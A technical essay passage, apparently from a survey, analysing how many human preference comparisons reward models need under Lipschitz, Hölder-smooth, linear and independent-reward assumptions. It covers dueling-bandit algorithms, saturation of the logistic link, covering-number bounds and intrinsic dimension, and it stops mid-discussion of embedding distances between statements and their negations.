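If 82 of 100 annotators choose $a$, the estimated margin is about 1.5. But the 95% interval for the true probability runs from 0.74 to 0.90, which corresponds to margins from 1.07 to 2.15. In the example with $L = 2$ and distances summing to 0.5, using the lower limit reduces the guaranteed margin from 0.5 to 0.07, so a hundred labels on one pair are only just enough to carry the preference over.

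Wang and colleagues turn this into a general procedure. Their algorithm compares a new item $m$ times with one fixed item, averages the outcomes, and finds the reward difference that would produce this average, which gives the reward up to a constant. To use fewer labels, it keeps a set of reward functions that still fit the data and collects comparisons only when these functions differ on the new item.

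Ordinary preference datasets have one label per pair, so we have to estimate the winning share from neighbouring pairs. Suppose we pool all pairs whose first response is within 0.1 of $a$ and whose second is within 0.1 of $b$. With $L = 2$, each of these pairs has a margin within 0.4 of $m$, and its preference probability is within 0.1 of the probability for $a$ and $b$. Pooling more widely reduces the noise but increases this bias. The number of labels a fixed dataset needs to keep both small depends on how many regions it must cover, which the next section discusses.

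Inverting the link also requires knowing the correct link. Wang and colleagues construct a case with three outcomes, in which people prefer the best to the middle one 70% of the time, the middle one to the worst 80% of the time, and the best to the worst 90.3% of the time. A logistic link fits these figures with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386, and a different link fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. A gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome and a 39% chance of the worst is on average slightly worse than the middle outcome under the logistic link, but slightly better under the other. (The paper prints the two chances the other way round, which would make the gamble worse under both links.) Both links put the three outcomes in the same order, so an error in the link matters less for ranking compared responses than for carrying a margin over to new ones.

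### Why the link must be bi-Lipschitz

Carrying a preference over with labels uses the link in both directions. Sharma and colleagues state the condition it must meet, for any reward differences $u \ge v$ within the range that can occur:

$$\lambda(u - v) \le \rho(u) - \rho(v) \le \Gamma(u - v), \qquad 0 < \lambda \le \Gamma,$$

where $\rho$ is the link. In other words, the link must be bi-Lipschitz. The upper limit $\Gamma$ makes it safe to pool neighbours, because close rewards then produce close probabilities. The lower limit $\lambda$ makes it safe to invert the link: an error of 0.01 in the probability becomes an error of at most $0.01/\lambda$ in the margin.

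If annotators always choose the better response, however small the difference, their labels can show only the order of two rewards, not the margin between them. Dividing every reward by a thousand would leave every label unchanged, and the smaller rewards would still satisfy the Lipschitz condition with the same $L$. The labels therefore don't guarantee a margin of any particular positive size, so the preference doesn't provably extend to any unseen responses, even those very close to the sampled ones.

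Wang and colleagues show that perfectly consistent choices also leave decisions undetermined. In their example, everyone prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and outcome 2 to outcome 3. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these choices, and so do rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5. A 50/50 gamble between outcomes 1 and 3 is worse than outcome 2 under the first set of rewards and better under the second.

The logistic link has a positive slope everywhere, but the slope becomes tiny when preferences are nearly certain. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, call this saturation. The slope at a reward difference $u$ is roughly $e^{-|u|}$, so if rewards range from $-B$ to $B$, the factor $1/\lambda$ can reach about $e^{2B}$. The usual large-sample formula shows how many labels on a single pair it takes to estimate the margin with a standard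 error of 0.5:

| True margin | Probability of preferring the better response | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 89 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 602 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | about 88,000 |

With 100 labels, margins of 5 and 10 are hard to tell apart. At a margin of 5, all 100 annotators agree about half the time, and at a margin of 10 they almost always do. When they all agree, inverting the link function gives an infinite estimate of the margin.

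This instability affects the upper end of the estimate more than the lower end. If 100 out of 100 annotators prefer $a$, we can be 95% confident that the probability is above 0.97 and the margin above 3.5. With $L = 2$, the preference then carries over to any pair of unseen responses whose distances from the sampled ones sum to less than 1.75. Near-certain preferences therefore support a cautious guarantee, although the true margin might justify a much wider one. The reward function itself is hard to estimate from them, because a very wrong estimate can fit the labels almost perfectly.

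Choosing comparisons well can reduce the problem. Zhang and colleagues propose an algorithm, SI-CDB, that picks two responses in each round. The first is the best response under the reward function that best fits past labels. To pick the second, the algorithm searches all reward functions that fit almost as well, and favours a response that appears to have a high reward and whose reward gap from the first varies across these functions. As learning proceeds, both responses become nearly optimal, so their rewards are close together, where the logistic link is steepest.

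For linear rewards with $d$ features, the algorithm's total loss of reward over $T$ rounds grows at most like

$$d\sqrt{BT} + \frac{d^2B^2}{\sigma'(2B)^2},$$

up to constants and logarithms, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function. The part that grows with $\sqrt{T}$ no longer contains the exponential factor. The other part still does, and it can dominate for a very long time. With $B = 1$ and one feature, the first term overtakes it after about 8,000 rounds. With $B = 5$, that takes about $3 \times 10^{19}$ rounds. This is only an upper bound, and the algorithm may do better in practice, but the bound does not show that saturation is harmless at realistic sample sizes.

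### Comparing regions through a common reference

The argument so far covers only responses near one sampled pair. To find the best response in the whole space, a learner must also compare regions that are far apart, and win rates alone aren't enough for this. Suppose responses in one region beat their opponent 70% of the time, while those in another region beat a different opponent 60% of the time. If the first opponent has a reward of 0 and the second 0.5, the responses have rewards of about 0.85 and 0.91, so the region with the lower win rate is better.

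Sharma and colleagues solve this problem by comparing every option with the same reference. An option's win rate against a fixed opponent rises with its reward, so these win rates rank options from any region. Their algorithm, ARC-DUELLI, applies this idea to options in a unit cube with $d$ dimensions, where the reward has a Lipschitz constant of 1. It works in rounds, each with one reference:

1. The algorithm takes a region, which is at first the whole cube, and draws random options from it. Each option meets the reference once. A region of width $r$ receives $16\log(T/\delta)/r^2$ comparisons, where $T$ is the total budget and $\delta$ sets the tolerated probability of failure. The region's score is its share of wins minus one half.
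2. The algorithm compares this score with a benchmark, which is the score of the previous round's best region against the same reference. If the region falls short by more than $2r(1+\Gamma)$, the algorithm discards it. Otherwise it halves the region along every dimension, which creates $2^d$ smaller regions, and repeats the first step for each.
3. At the finest width allowed in the round, the algorithm stops dividing and picks the region with the highest score. It draws the next reference from that region and estimates a new benchmark with fresh comparisons.

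The first reference is random. Each later round starts again from the whole cube, with one more level of division and a reference that should be better than the last.

The Lipschitz condition explains the threshold in the second step. A region's score is an average over many options, and the algorithm uses it to judge every option in the region. Rewards within a region of width $r$ differ by at most $r$, so win probabilities differ by at most $\Gamma r$. The algorithm makes enough comparisons to keep the sampling error below $r$ with high probability. A score is then within $(1+\Gamma)r$ of the correct value for any option in the region, and the difference between two scores is off by at most twice that. Unless the sampling errors are unusually large, the region containing the best option therefore scores at most $2(1+\Gamma)r$ below the benchmark, and the algorithm keeps it.

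This rule is very cautious at first. For the logistic link, $\Gamma$ is 1/4, so the threshold is $2.5r$. But when rewards differ by at most 1, win rates stay within 0.23 of one half, and the benchmark soon settles near zero because it compares a region with one of its own members. To be discarded, a region of width 1/8 would have to fall short by 0.31, which is impossible. The algorithm therefore cannot discard any region until the width reaches 1/16, at which point there are 256 regions in two dimensions and about $10^{12}$ in ten.

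### How fast the learner improves

Sharma and colleagues measure performance by regret. For each comparison, they take the probability that the best option would beat the first option and subtract one half, do the same for the second option, and add the two results. A learner that always compared the best option with itself would have no regret. Over $T$ comparisons, ARC-DUELLI's total regret grows at most like

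$$T^{(d_z+1)/(d_z+2)},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d_z$ is the zooming dimension, which describes how much of the space is nearly as good as the best option. To define it, take all options that the best one beats with probability at most $1/2 + \varepsilon$, and count how many balls of radius $\varepsilon$ it takes to cover them. If this number grows no faster than $\varepsilon^{-d_z}$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the zooming dimension is $d_z$.

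The shape of the reward near its maximum determines $d_z$. In two dimensions, a sharp cone has $d_z = 0$, because the nearly optimal set shrinks as fast as the balls do. A smooth quadratic peak has $d_z = 1$, because options near the top are almost equally good over a wider area. A square on which every option is optimal has $d_z = 2$. The average regret per comparison falls like $T^{-1/(d_z+2)}$, so reducing it to 0.1 takes about 100 comparisons for the cone, 1,000 for the quadratic peak and 10,000 for the square, ignoring constants and logarithms.

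So a sharp peak is easier to locate than a flat one, even when both satisfy the same Lipschitz condition. The dimension of the space also matters. A quadratic peak in $d$ dimensions has a zooming dimension of $d/2$, or 2,048 for a feature vector with 4,096 coordinates. The bound would then be useless unless the responses filled only a small part of that space.

The link affects the constants in the bound. For every option in a surviving region, the gap from the optimum, again measured in win probability, is at most $\kappa(2\kappa+4)(1+\Gamma)$ times the width of the region's parent, where $\kappa = \Gamma/\lambda$. With reward differences of at most 1, the logistic link gives $\kappa = 1.27$ and a multiplier of about 10. If differences could reach 5, $\kappa$ would be about 38 and the multiplier about 3,700. Saturation would therefore be a problem for this algorithm too over a wider range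 of rewards.

For the linear link, the paper proves that no algorithm can learn faster, apart from logarithmic factors. This link makes the preference probability $\tfrac12(1 + \mu(x) - \mu(y))$, where $\mu$ is a reward between 0 and 1. Suppose a learner can try an option and observe a success with probability $\mu$. It can simulate a comparison by trying both options once and declaring the one that succeeded the winner, or tossing a coin if both succeed or both fail. The simulated winner then has the probability that the linear link prescribes, and the learner's total regret is twice that of the comparison-based algorithm. A faster method for learning from comparisons would therefore yield an equally fast method for learning from rewards, which earlier work had already ruled out.

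Under the linear link, comparisons therefore give a growth rate no worse than noisy rewards do. The proof does not cover the logistic link, so it leaves open whether ARC-DUELLI is also optimal under the Bradley-Terry model.

### What the experiments test

The experiments use simulated annotators and artificial rewards on simple geometric spaces. In the main experiment, the reward on a unit square has a single maximum at (0.3, 0.1), and the logistic link generates the labels. Sharma and colleagues start the algorithm from a poor reference at (0.9, 0.9) and give it $10^8$ comparisons. The reference moves close to the maximum in all 50 runs. The algorithm's regret is clearly lower than that of Interleaved Filter, an older algorithm, applied to a uniform grid of options.

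The results are similar from random starting points, with five different links, and for six other reward shapes, including a ring of optimal options and two peaks of nearly equal height. The reference still improves in three and four dimensions, but the algorithm completes fewer rounds because the number of regions grows quickly with dimension.

It is less clear how much of this success comes from discarding regions. According to the paper's formula for sample sizes, the main experiment has the budget for only five rounds, and the threshold in those rounds is too high to discard any region. Unless the code used smaller samples, the algorithm in effect scored a complete grid against a common reference, and the experiments support using a common reference more than they support discarding regions.

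The experiments also don't test whether the assumptions hold for people, since the rewards were Lipschitz by construction and the algorithm knew the constants. It needs the zooming dimension to decide how finely to divide the space and $\Gamma$ to set the threshold for discarding regions. If $\Gamma$ is set too low, the algorithm may discard the region that contains the best option. If it is set too high, the algorithm keeps poor regions for longer and wastes comparisons. The same applies to the Lipschitz constant $L$, because the threshold for general $L$ is $2r(1+L\Gamma)$. A learner that underestimates how steep the reward is may therefore discard the best responses.

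### When the comparisons are already fixed

ARC-DUELLI, SI-CDB and the procedure of Wang and colleagues choose their own comparisons. They can return to an uncertain region, repeat a comparison, or pair two responses of similar quality to avoid saturation. None of this is possible when a reward model is trained on an existing preference dataset. The pairs in such a dataset usually have no common reference, and the region where the model is later used may contain no labels. Wang and colleagues add that collecting a good dataset in advance can be as hard as the learning problem it is meant to solve, because one must first find the responses worth comparing.

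Text is harder to work with than a unit square, even for a learner that can ask questions. ARC-DUELLI can draw an option from any region. With language, someone would have to write a response whose feature vector falls in the chosen region, and some regions may contain no sensible text.

In a fixed dataset, chains of neighbouring responses can partly replace the common reference. Suppose $a$ beats $b$ by 1.0 in one comparison, $c$ beats $e$ by 0.8 in another, and $b$ and $c$ are 0.3 apart in feature space. With $L = 2$, the rewards of $b$ and $c$ differ by at most 0.6, so $a$ must beat $e$ by at least $1.0 + 0.8 - 0.6 = 1.2$, although nobody compared them. In a longer chain, each join lowers the bound by $L$ times the gap, and the error in each estimated margin lowers it further. Whether such chains can connect distant regions depends on how densely the sampled responses fill the space between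 them.

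## How many comparisons does learning a smooth reward take?

If we know only that a reward is Lipschitz, the number of comparisons we need to learn it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions that the feature vectors fill. In two dimensions, about ten thousand comparisons can be enough. A language model's last hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and if responses filled all of them, no dataset would be large enough. Reward models that learn from a million comparisons must therefore benefit from something besides smoothness.

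### Counting balls

The covering number of a region is the number of balls of a given radius needed to cover it. Suppose the feature vectors fill a unit cube with $d$ dimensions, the distance between two vectors is their largest coordinate difference, and $L = 1$. Rewards then differ by at most 1. Suppose also that we want to know each reward to within 0.1.

Suppose first that annotators could report exact rewards. Any response within 0.1 of a scored one has a reward within 0.1 of that score, so it is enough to cover the cube with balls of radius 0.1 and score the centre of each. Under this distance, a ball is a cube with sides of 0.2. Five fit along each edge of the full cube, so the cover needs $5^d$ balls.

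No set of fewer than $5^d$ responses would work. The ball of radius 0.1 around each scored response fills a share $0.2^d$ of the volume, so fewer than $5^d$ balls leave a gap, and a response in the gap is more than 0.1 from every scored response. If all the scored rewards are equal, the Lipschitz condition allows this response's reward to be more than 0.1 higher or more than 0.1 lower, and no estimate is within 0.1 of both.

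| Dimensions $d$ | Balls of radius 0.1 | Factor by which data must grow to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 16 |
| 10 | about 9.8 million | 4,096 |
| 16 | about 150 billion | about 260,000 |
| 4,096 | about $10^{2863}$ | roughly $10^{1234}$ |

A steeper reward needs smaller balls. With $L = 2$ the radius must be 0.05, and the number of balls rises to $10^d$, which is 100 in two dimensions and 10 billion in ten.

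### From balls to comparisons

Comparisons are noisy, so each ball needs many of them. If annotators compare the centre of a ball with a common reference of similar quality, estimating the reward difference with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 labels. The 25 balls in two dimensions then need 10,000 labels, and the 9.8 million balls in ten dimensions need about 4 billion. A million labels would be enough for 2,500 balls, which can cover a region in four dimensions but not in five.

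For a general error $\varepsilon$, the number of balls grows like $\varepsilon^{-d}$ and the number of labels per ball like $\varepsilon^{-2}$. The total number of comparisons $N$ therefore grows like $\varepsilon^{-(d+2)}$, or equivalently

$$\varepsilon \propto N^{-1/(d+2)}.$$

Halving the error multiplies the data by $2^{d+2}$, which is the last column of the table. Statisticians call this growth the curse of dimensionality.

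The assumption and the rate predate reward models and come from nonparametric regression, in which statisticians estimate an unknown function from noisy measurements without assuming a formula for it. Research on contextual bandits later adopted the Lipschitz assumption. A contextual bandit algorithm receives a context, picks an action and observes a reward. The Lipschitz assumption lets it use that reward to estimate the rewards for similar contexts and actions.

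### A guarantee for neural networks

In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) derive a similar rate for a neural network that fits the comparisons as well as possible, which is closer to how reward models are trained than dividing feature space into balls. They represent prompts as points in the $d$-dimensional unit cube and assume a finite set of possible responses. They also assume that the reward for each response is a Hölder-smooth function of the prompt with exponent $\beta$. The case $\beta = 1$ is essentially the Lipschitz condition, although their definition also requires first derivatives to exist. For each prompt, they require the rewards of all responses to sum to zero, which removes the arbitrary offset.

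Their theorem bounds the squared error of the learned reward, summed over responses and averaged over prompts. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound shrinks like

$$N^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the bound scales as $N^{-1/(d+2)}$. Each halving of the bound therefore takes $2^{d+2}$ times as much data, since $(2^{d+2})^{-1/(d+2)} = 1/2$.

This result is weaker than the one from counting balls because it concerns the squared error. To halve the typical error, the squared error must fall to a quarter, which takes $4^{d+2}$ times as much data. In ten dimensions that is about 17 million times as much, compared with 4,096 times in the table. The difference probably comes from the proof, which bounds the sampling error of all possible networks at once, including those that fit the data badly.

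The rate results from a trade-off. A larger network can approximate the true reward more closely, but it can also fit more of the noise in the labels. Luo and colleagues balance the two by fixing the width and letting the depth grow roughly like $\sqrt{N}$. For a million comparisons, ten dimensions and $\beta = 1$, their formulas give a network 45,600 units wide with more than 300,000 layers.

At this size the bound can't be used to plan a dataset. The known factors in front of the rate multiply it by about 300,000, before including an unspecified constant and further factors that depend on the responses. One of the known factors is $(\log N)^2$. In ten dimensions it grows faster than $N^{-1/12}$ shrinks until $N$ reaches about 26 billion, so up to that point the main term of the bound gets worse as the data increase. The theorem describes only how the error eventually behaves as $N$ grows.

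In theory, a smoother reward would help. Halving the bound takes $2^{2+d/\beta}$ times as much data, so in ten dimensions the factor falls from 4,096 to 16 if $\beta$ rises from 1 to 5. But $\beta = 5$ means that derivatives up to the fifth order exist and are bounded, which is a strong assumption about people's preferences. The bound's constant also contains the factor $(\lfloor\beta\rfloor+1)^4 d^{\lfloor\beta\rfloor+1}$, which rises from 1,600 to 1.3 billion with the same change in $\beta$.

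### When an inaccurate reward still picks the best response

An error in the estimated reward matters only if it changes which response is chosen. Luo and colleagues therefore also bound the regret, the average true reward lost by choosing the response with the highest estimated reward instead of the best one. If the best response has a much higher true reward than the others, even a fairly inaccurate reward model will choose it.

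They express this idea as a margin condition. For each rival response, consider the prompts on which the best response beats the rival with a probability of at most $1/2 + t$. The share of such prompts must be at most

$$c\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$$

for some constant $c$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, halving $t$ halves the limit on the share of close calls. With $\alpha = 0.9$, it divides the limit by 512. Larger values of $\alpha$ thus mean clearer preferences.

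Under this condition, the regret is at most proportional to the squared error raised to the power $1/(3-2\alpha)$. In ten dimensions with $\beta = 1$, halving the regret bound takes about 17 million times as much data if $\alpha = 0.5$, and close to 4,096 times as much if $\alpha$ is near 1. Without any margin condition, the paper's exponent is $1/3$, and halving the bound takes about 69 billion times as much data.

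That last figure is too pessimistic. If a reward model scores a worse response above the best one, its errors on the two responses add up to at least the lost reward, so the regret is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the squared error. This bound gives an exponent of $1/2$ and a factor of 17 million without any assumption about margins, so the paper's margin condition improves the rate only when $\alpha$ is above 0.5.

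Luo and colleagues use simulations to test the trade-off in network size and the effect of unclear labels. Each prompt is a random point in ten dimensions with two possible responses, and the reward is a sine wave. They train networks with widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13 on 16,384 comparisons, and repeat each configuration 50 times. As the networks grow, regret falls and then rises, but a broad range of sizes does nearly as well as the best. In the other experiment, they replace the preference probabilities of 10% to 80% of the training pairs with random values between 0.4 and 0.6. As the share of corrupted pairs grows, regret rises and varies more between runs.

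Neither experiment tests the rate, because the number of comparisons never changes. The rewards are also easier to learn than the theorem assumes. They depend on the prompt only through a single weighted sum of its transformed coordinates, so they vary in only one of ten directions. The corruption experiment shows that near-random labels are harmful, which isn't quite the same as showing that larger true margins help. With 80% corruption, only about 3,300 informative comparisons remain, so a smaller clean dataset might have had a similar effect.

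### Unseen prompts, but not unseen responses

Luo and colleagues describe $d$ as the dimension of the prompt and response together, but their smoothness assumption is only that the reward of a fixed response changes gradually as the prompt changes. The assumption does not relate the rewards of different responses, and the proof uses a separate network for each response.

This would suit a system that chooses from a fixed set of answers. Suppose every question about stains has the same three answers: blot, scrub, or pour on white wine. After enough comparisons of these answers to questions about carpets and sofas, the theorem covers a new question about a rug. It doesn't cover a fourth answer that no annotator has compared, because no network has learned to score it and the other three answers provide no information about it.

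The theorem also requires the comparisons to connect all the responses well. The comparisons form a graph in which each response is a point and each compared pair is a line, weighted by its share of the comparisons. The second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix, $\lambda_2$, measures how well the graph is connected, and the error bound is proportional to $1/\lambda_2$. If any response has no comparisons, $\lambda_2$ is zero and the bound is infinite.

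The shape of the graph strongly affects $1/\lambda_2$. For 100 responses, it is about 50 if annotators compare all pairs equally often, and 99 if they compare every response with one common reference. If they compare each response only with the next, it is about 100,000, because errors accumulate along the chain. Luo and colleagues give an example with four responses in which annotators compare the fourth only once. Adding comparisons among the other three then increases $1/\lambda_2$ in proportion to the size of the dataset, so the guarantee never improves.

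For $n$ responses, even the best graph has $1/\lambda_2$ of at least $(n-1)/2$. There are about $10^{30}$ sensible 100-token answers even by a cautious count, so treating each one as a separate item is infeasible. Smoothness across responses would in effect add edges to the graph, because it limits how much the rewards of two similar responses can differ even if nobody has compared them.

### Smoothness over prompts and responses together

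*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* makes that stronger assumption by treating the reward as a Hölder-smooth function of the prompt and response together. One network scores every prompt-response pair, so comparisons of similar responses provide information about a response that nobody compared.

The theorem measures how well the network predicts preference probabilities. Its error measure is a truncated KL risk: the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, with a cap so that one very bad prediction cannot make the average infinite. Apart from constants, logarithms and a factor for the depth of the network, the risk is at most proportional to

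$$n^{-\frac{(1+\tau)\beta}{(1+\tau)\beta+d}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The number $\tau$, between 0 and 1, describes how rare lopsided comparisons are. For any small $t$, the share of comparisons in which a given response wins with probability below $t$ must be at most proportional to $t^\tau$. With $\tau = 0$ this is no restriction.

For $\beta = 1$ and $\tau = 1$, the risk falls like $n^{-2/(d+2)}$. KL risk behaves like a squared error, so the typical error in the probabilities falls like $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, which is the rate we found by counting balls. If lopsided pairs are common and $\tau = 0$, halving the typical error takes $4^{d+1}$ times as much data, which in ten dimensions is about 4 million times, compared with 4,096 times for $\tau = 1$.

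Lopsided pairs also make it harder to recover rewards from probabilities, because the probability saturates when the reward difference is large. An error of 0.001 in the probability becomes an error of about 0.007 in the reward difference if the true difference is 1.5, and about 0.15 if it is 5. The paper concludes that annotators should compare responses that are relatively close in reward.

This is compatible with Luo and colleagues' margin condition, which calls for clear preferences, because that condition helps a finished reward model choose correctly, whereas close comparisons help to estimate the reward. Their bound also weakens when comparisons are lopsided, through a constant that rises from about 7 to about 750 when the largest reward difference under the Bradley-Terry model rises from 1 to 5. If one response is far better than all its rivals, a reward model can easily learn that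 it is the best but not by how much. Knowing which response is best is enough for best-of-$n$ selection, but carrying the full margin over to other responses also requires knowing the size of the difference.

This theorem covers responses that nobody has compared, but only on average, and only if they come from the same distribution as the training pairs. An average error of 0.01 is compatible with an error of 10 on one response in a thousand. Best-of-1,000 selection would probably pick such a response if the error made its score too high. Selection needs the much stronger guarantee that counting balls gave, which holds for every response.

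### What a linear reward saves

A linear reward has a fixed slope in each direction of feature space, so a comparison in one region provides information about the reward everywhere. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known, fixed features. For each compared pair, take the estimated reward difference minus the true one. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the root mean square of these errors over the dataset is at most

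$$C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the range of possible rewards. The dimension is no longer in the exponent. Halving the error takes four times as much data in any number of dimensions, and twice as many features require about twice as much data. If we ignore $C$ and $\gamma$, 4,096 features and about 400,000 comparisons give an error of 0.1, whereas covering the same space with balls would take about $10^{2863}$ of them.

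The saving comes from linearity, which is a much stronger assumption than smoothness and fails for the four carpet responses. Saturation is also still a problem, because the factor $1/\gamma^2$ grows from about 26 when the smallest slope, $\gamma$, is at a reward difference of 1 to about 23,000 when it is at a difference of 5.

The bound above applies to pairs in the dataset. Extending it to new responses also requires the compared pairs to differ enough in every direction of the feature space. Suppose there are two features, and 99% of comparisons are between responses that differ by 1 in the first feature only, while the rest differ by 1 in the second only. The estimate of the second feature's weight is then about ten times less precise than that of the first. If no compared pair differs in the second feature, its weight could be anything, and a new response that differs in it could have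 any reward. Including every direction is much easier than covering every location in the space. A few thousand well-chosen pairs can span a space with 4,096 dimensions.

Here, a reward estimate can also be accurate on average and still lead to bad selections. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four responses in which choosing the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. They propose a pessimistic rule that subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimate, which lowers the scores of responses that the data cover badly. In the same example, this rule's loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

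Ranking several responses supplies multiple comparisons, but it doesn't reduce the data requirement as much as the number of pairs suggests. Zhu and colleagues also study rankings, and the sample size in their bound is the number of rankings, so the six pairs from a ranking of four responses count as one observation. Developers often split rankings into pairs, which still leads to the correct weights with enough data, but fitting the complete rankings is more efficient in large samples.

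*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the linear reward but studies a different stage of training. Li and colleagues assume the true reward of any response is available and ask how many prompts reinforcement learning needs. If the features vary in every direction, a number of prompts roughly proportional to $d$ is enough to identify the true weights exactly. They consider this condition unrealistic because limited prompt diversity leaves some directions without data.

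Their weaker condition requires the data to cover more and more of the feature space as the number of prompts $n$ grows, so that the uncovered part of any feature vector shrinks. The policy's loss of reward then falls as $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, even though the weights may never be identifiable. The Lipschitz property of a linear reward helps here because a short uncovered part can change the reward only slightly. But the true rewards are given, so the result doesn't establish how many comparisons a reward model needs.

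### Learning from comparisons without smoothness

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) assumes the opposite extreme, in which the rewards of different responses are drawn independently from the same normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. Comparing two responses therefore provides no information about a third. Each response is a possible answer to a new prompt with probability $p$, which measures how much the sets of possible answers to different prompts overlap.

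The question also changes, from how accurately we can learn the reward to how much reward we can gain by using it. With $M$ comparisons, annotators see at most $2M$ different responses, and on average $2pM$ of these are possible answers to a new prompt. Even if we knew their rewards exactly, the best of $m$ independent normal draws would on average exceed the mean by no more than $s\sqrt{2\log m}$. The gain over a policy that ignores the comparisons is therefore at most

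$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new policy and the original one. Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-designed set of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same order. It takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compares every pair of them once, which for a million comparisons means about 1,400 responses.

If $K$ is large enough not to matter, a million comparisons allow a gain of at most 5.4 standard deviations when every response suits every prompt. The limit falls to 3.9 if one response in a thousand suits a given prompt, 1.5 if one in a million does, and 0.06 if one in a billion does. For open-ended questions, the overlap in exact wording is presumably tiny, so without generalisation a large preference dataset would be almost useless for new prompts.

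The gain also grows very slowly with more data. Doubling it requires raising the number of useful comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

The experiments follow this pattern closely. A reward model with 70 billion parameters replaces human annotators and labels between 600 and 300,000 pairs. Aouad and colleagues train smaller reward models on these labels, use them for best-of-$n$ selection on 128 new prompts, and record the highest gain each achieves, as scored by the large model. For the smallest reward model, a formula based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explains 99.2% of the variation in this gain. Using $\log M$ instead explains 99.0%, which is not significantly different, while $\sqrt{M}$ explains 80.3% and $M$ explains 57.1%. For the two larger reward models with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits significantly better than all three alternatives.

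A good fit doesn't mean that rewards are independent. The team tested the reward models on new prompts with newly generated responses. If rewards were independent, the training labels would have contained no information about responses outside the training data, and the models would have gained almost nothing. The gains therefore depended on some regularity that the theory leaves out.

Smoothness in a moderate number of dimensions could produce nearly the same curve. Suppose the gain approached a ceiling at the rate $M^{-1/(d+2)}$ with $d = 20$. If this curve matched the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, the two would differ by less than 1% of the total rise anywhere in between. The experiments show that returns diminish quickly, but not which kind of regularity is responsible.

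### Low intrinsic dimension

The usual reply to the curse of dimensionality is that real data don't fill the space. The intrinsic dimension of a set of feature vectors is the number of independent directions one can move within the set. A curve in a space with 4,096 coordinates still has an intrinsic dimension of one, and the number of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ needed to cover it grows like $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^{4096}$. Zhu and colleagues state that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie on a low-dimensional manifold, a possibly curved surface within the larger space. Li and colleagues say the same and attribute it to limited prompt diversity.

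Smoothness alone could explain why reward models work only if the features had a very low intrinsic dimension. With a million comparisons, $L = 1$ and an error of 0.1, the earlier calculation allowed four dimensions. If the reward is twice as steep, it allows three. If we accept an error of 0.25, which is a quarter of the whole range of rewards, each dimension needs only two balls and each ball only 64 labels, so a million comparisons are enough for 13 dimensions. An intrinsic dimension of 50 is far below 4,096, but it would still require about $7 \times 10^{16}$ comparisons with an error of 0.25.

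Low intrinsic dimension doesn't automatically improve the other guarantees either. The theorems of Luo and colleagues and of *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* use the number of coordinates as $d$, so they would need new proofs to benefit from it. The linear bound depends on how many directions the feature vectors span, which can be much larger than their intrinsic dimension. A helix, for example, is a one-dimensional curve that spans three dimensions. A linear reward on it has three weights to learn, while learning a Lipschitz reward requires covering only the curve's one dimension.

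The intrinsic dimension also depends on which responses we consider. Best-of-$n$ selection draws its candidates from an unchanged language model, so they may stay close to the surface on which the labelled responses lie. Reinforcement learning changes the language model, and the new responses can move off that surface in directions along which the compared responses never differed. Even a cover of the original surface with very small balls provides little information about these responses, because the possible error grows by $L$ for each unit of distance from the surface.

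## Are human preferences smooth in a language model's features?

Human preferences probably change gradually with some properties of a response, such as its length or politeness, but one wrong word or digit can change the reward abruptly. The Lipschitz condition limits the reward difference per unit of distance between feature vectors, not per edited character, so it can still hold with a moderate $L$ if the feature map puts the right and wrong versions of a response far enough apart. Measurements suggest that many feature maps put them too close together.

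### Small edits with large effects

Five kinds of edit are hard cases for the assumption:

- Inserting "not" into "This medicine is safe during pregnancy" reverses the advice.
- Changing 408 to 418 makes a calculation of 17 × 24 wrong.
- Changing one character can break a program. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, give two Go programs that should find the largest prime factor of a non-prime number $n$. The correct one checks whether each divisor $j$ is prime. The other checks $n$ instead, which is never prime, so it always returns 1.
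- Replacing a real reference with an invented one makes a literature summary misleading.
- Adding a private person's home address makes a good answer unacceptable to people who treat privacy as an absolute rule.

Suppose 95% of annotators prefer the correct version, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 3. Then $L$ must be at least 3 if the two versions are 1 apart in feature space, and at least 300 if they are 0.01 apart.

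Absolute rules cause a further problem. If everyone rejects a response that breaks the rule, however good it is otherwise, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite reward gap, which no finite $L$ allows at any distance. The Lipschitz assumption therefore also requires a limit on how bad a violation can be.

### How far apart are a statement and its negation?

The best evidence on negation comes from embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for tasks such as search. Researchers usually compare these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. If we scale every vector to length 1, two vectors with similarity $c$ are a distance of $\sqrt{2 - 2c}$ apart.

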